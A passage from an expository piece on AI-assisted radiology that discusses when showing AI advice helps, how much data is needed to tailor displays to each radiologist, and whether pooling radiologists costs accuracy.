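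A radiologist may also stop paying attention. In the model in *When not to help* (2025), people can ignore advice even when it is always right, so a system must consider how showing advice now will affect later decisions. Variety might also matter. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) experimentally compares carefully chosen types of assistance with a random mixture. This comparison separates the benefit of choosing well from the effect of variety.

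### Enough data for each expert

Experts differ, so an average response may not suit any of them. With 20 radiologists and three displays, including the empty one, a system that chooses both the radiologist and the display has 60 options to evaluate for each kind of film. Excluding films that came with a clinical history, each radiologist in Gao and colleagues' data read only 15 films without predictions and 15 with them. If a radiologist is right about 75% of the time, the difference between two sets of 15 readings has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Reducing that error to 2.5 points would take about 600 readings with each display. Gao and colleagues pooled the radiologists and left their identities out of the model.

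Pooling may reduce accuracy only slightly in some tasks. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that the curve differed between more and less careful participants, but estimated that separate policies for such groups would raise accuracy by at most half a point. Radiologists may differ more, since very experienced readers in the mammography experiment resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones. A hospital could start with one estimate for each level of experience and adjust it for each radiologist as their readings accumulate.
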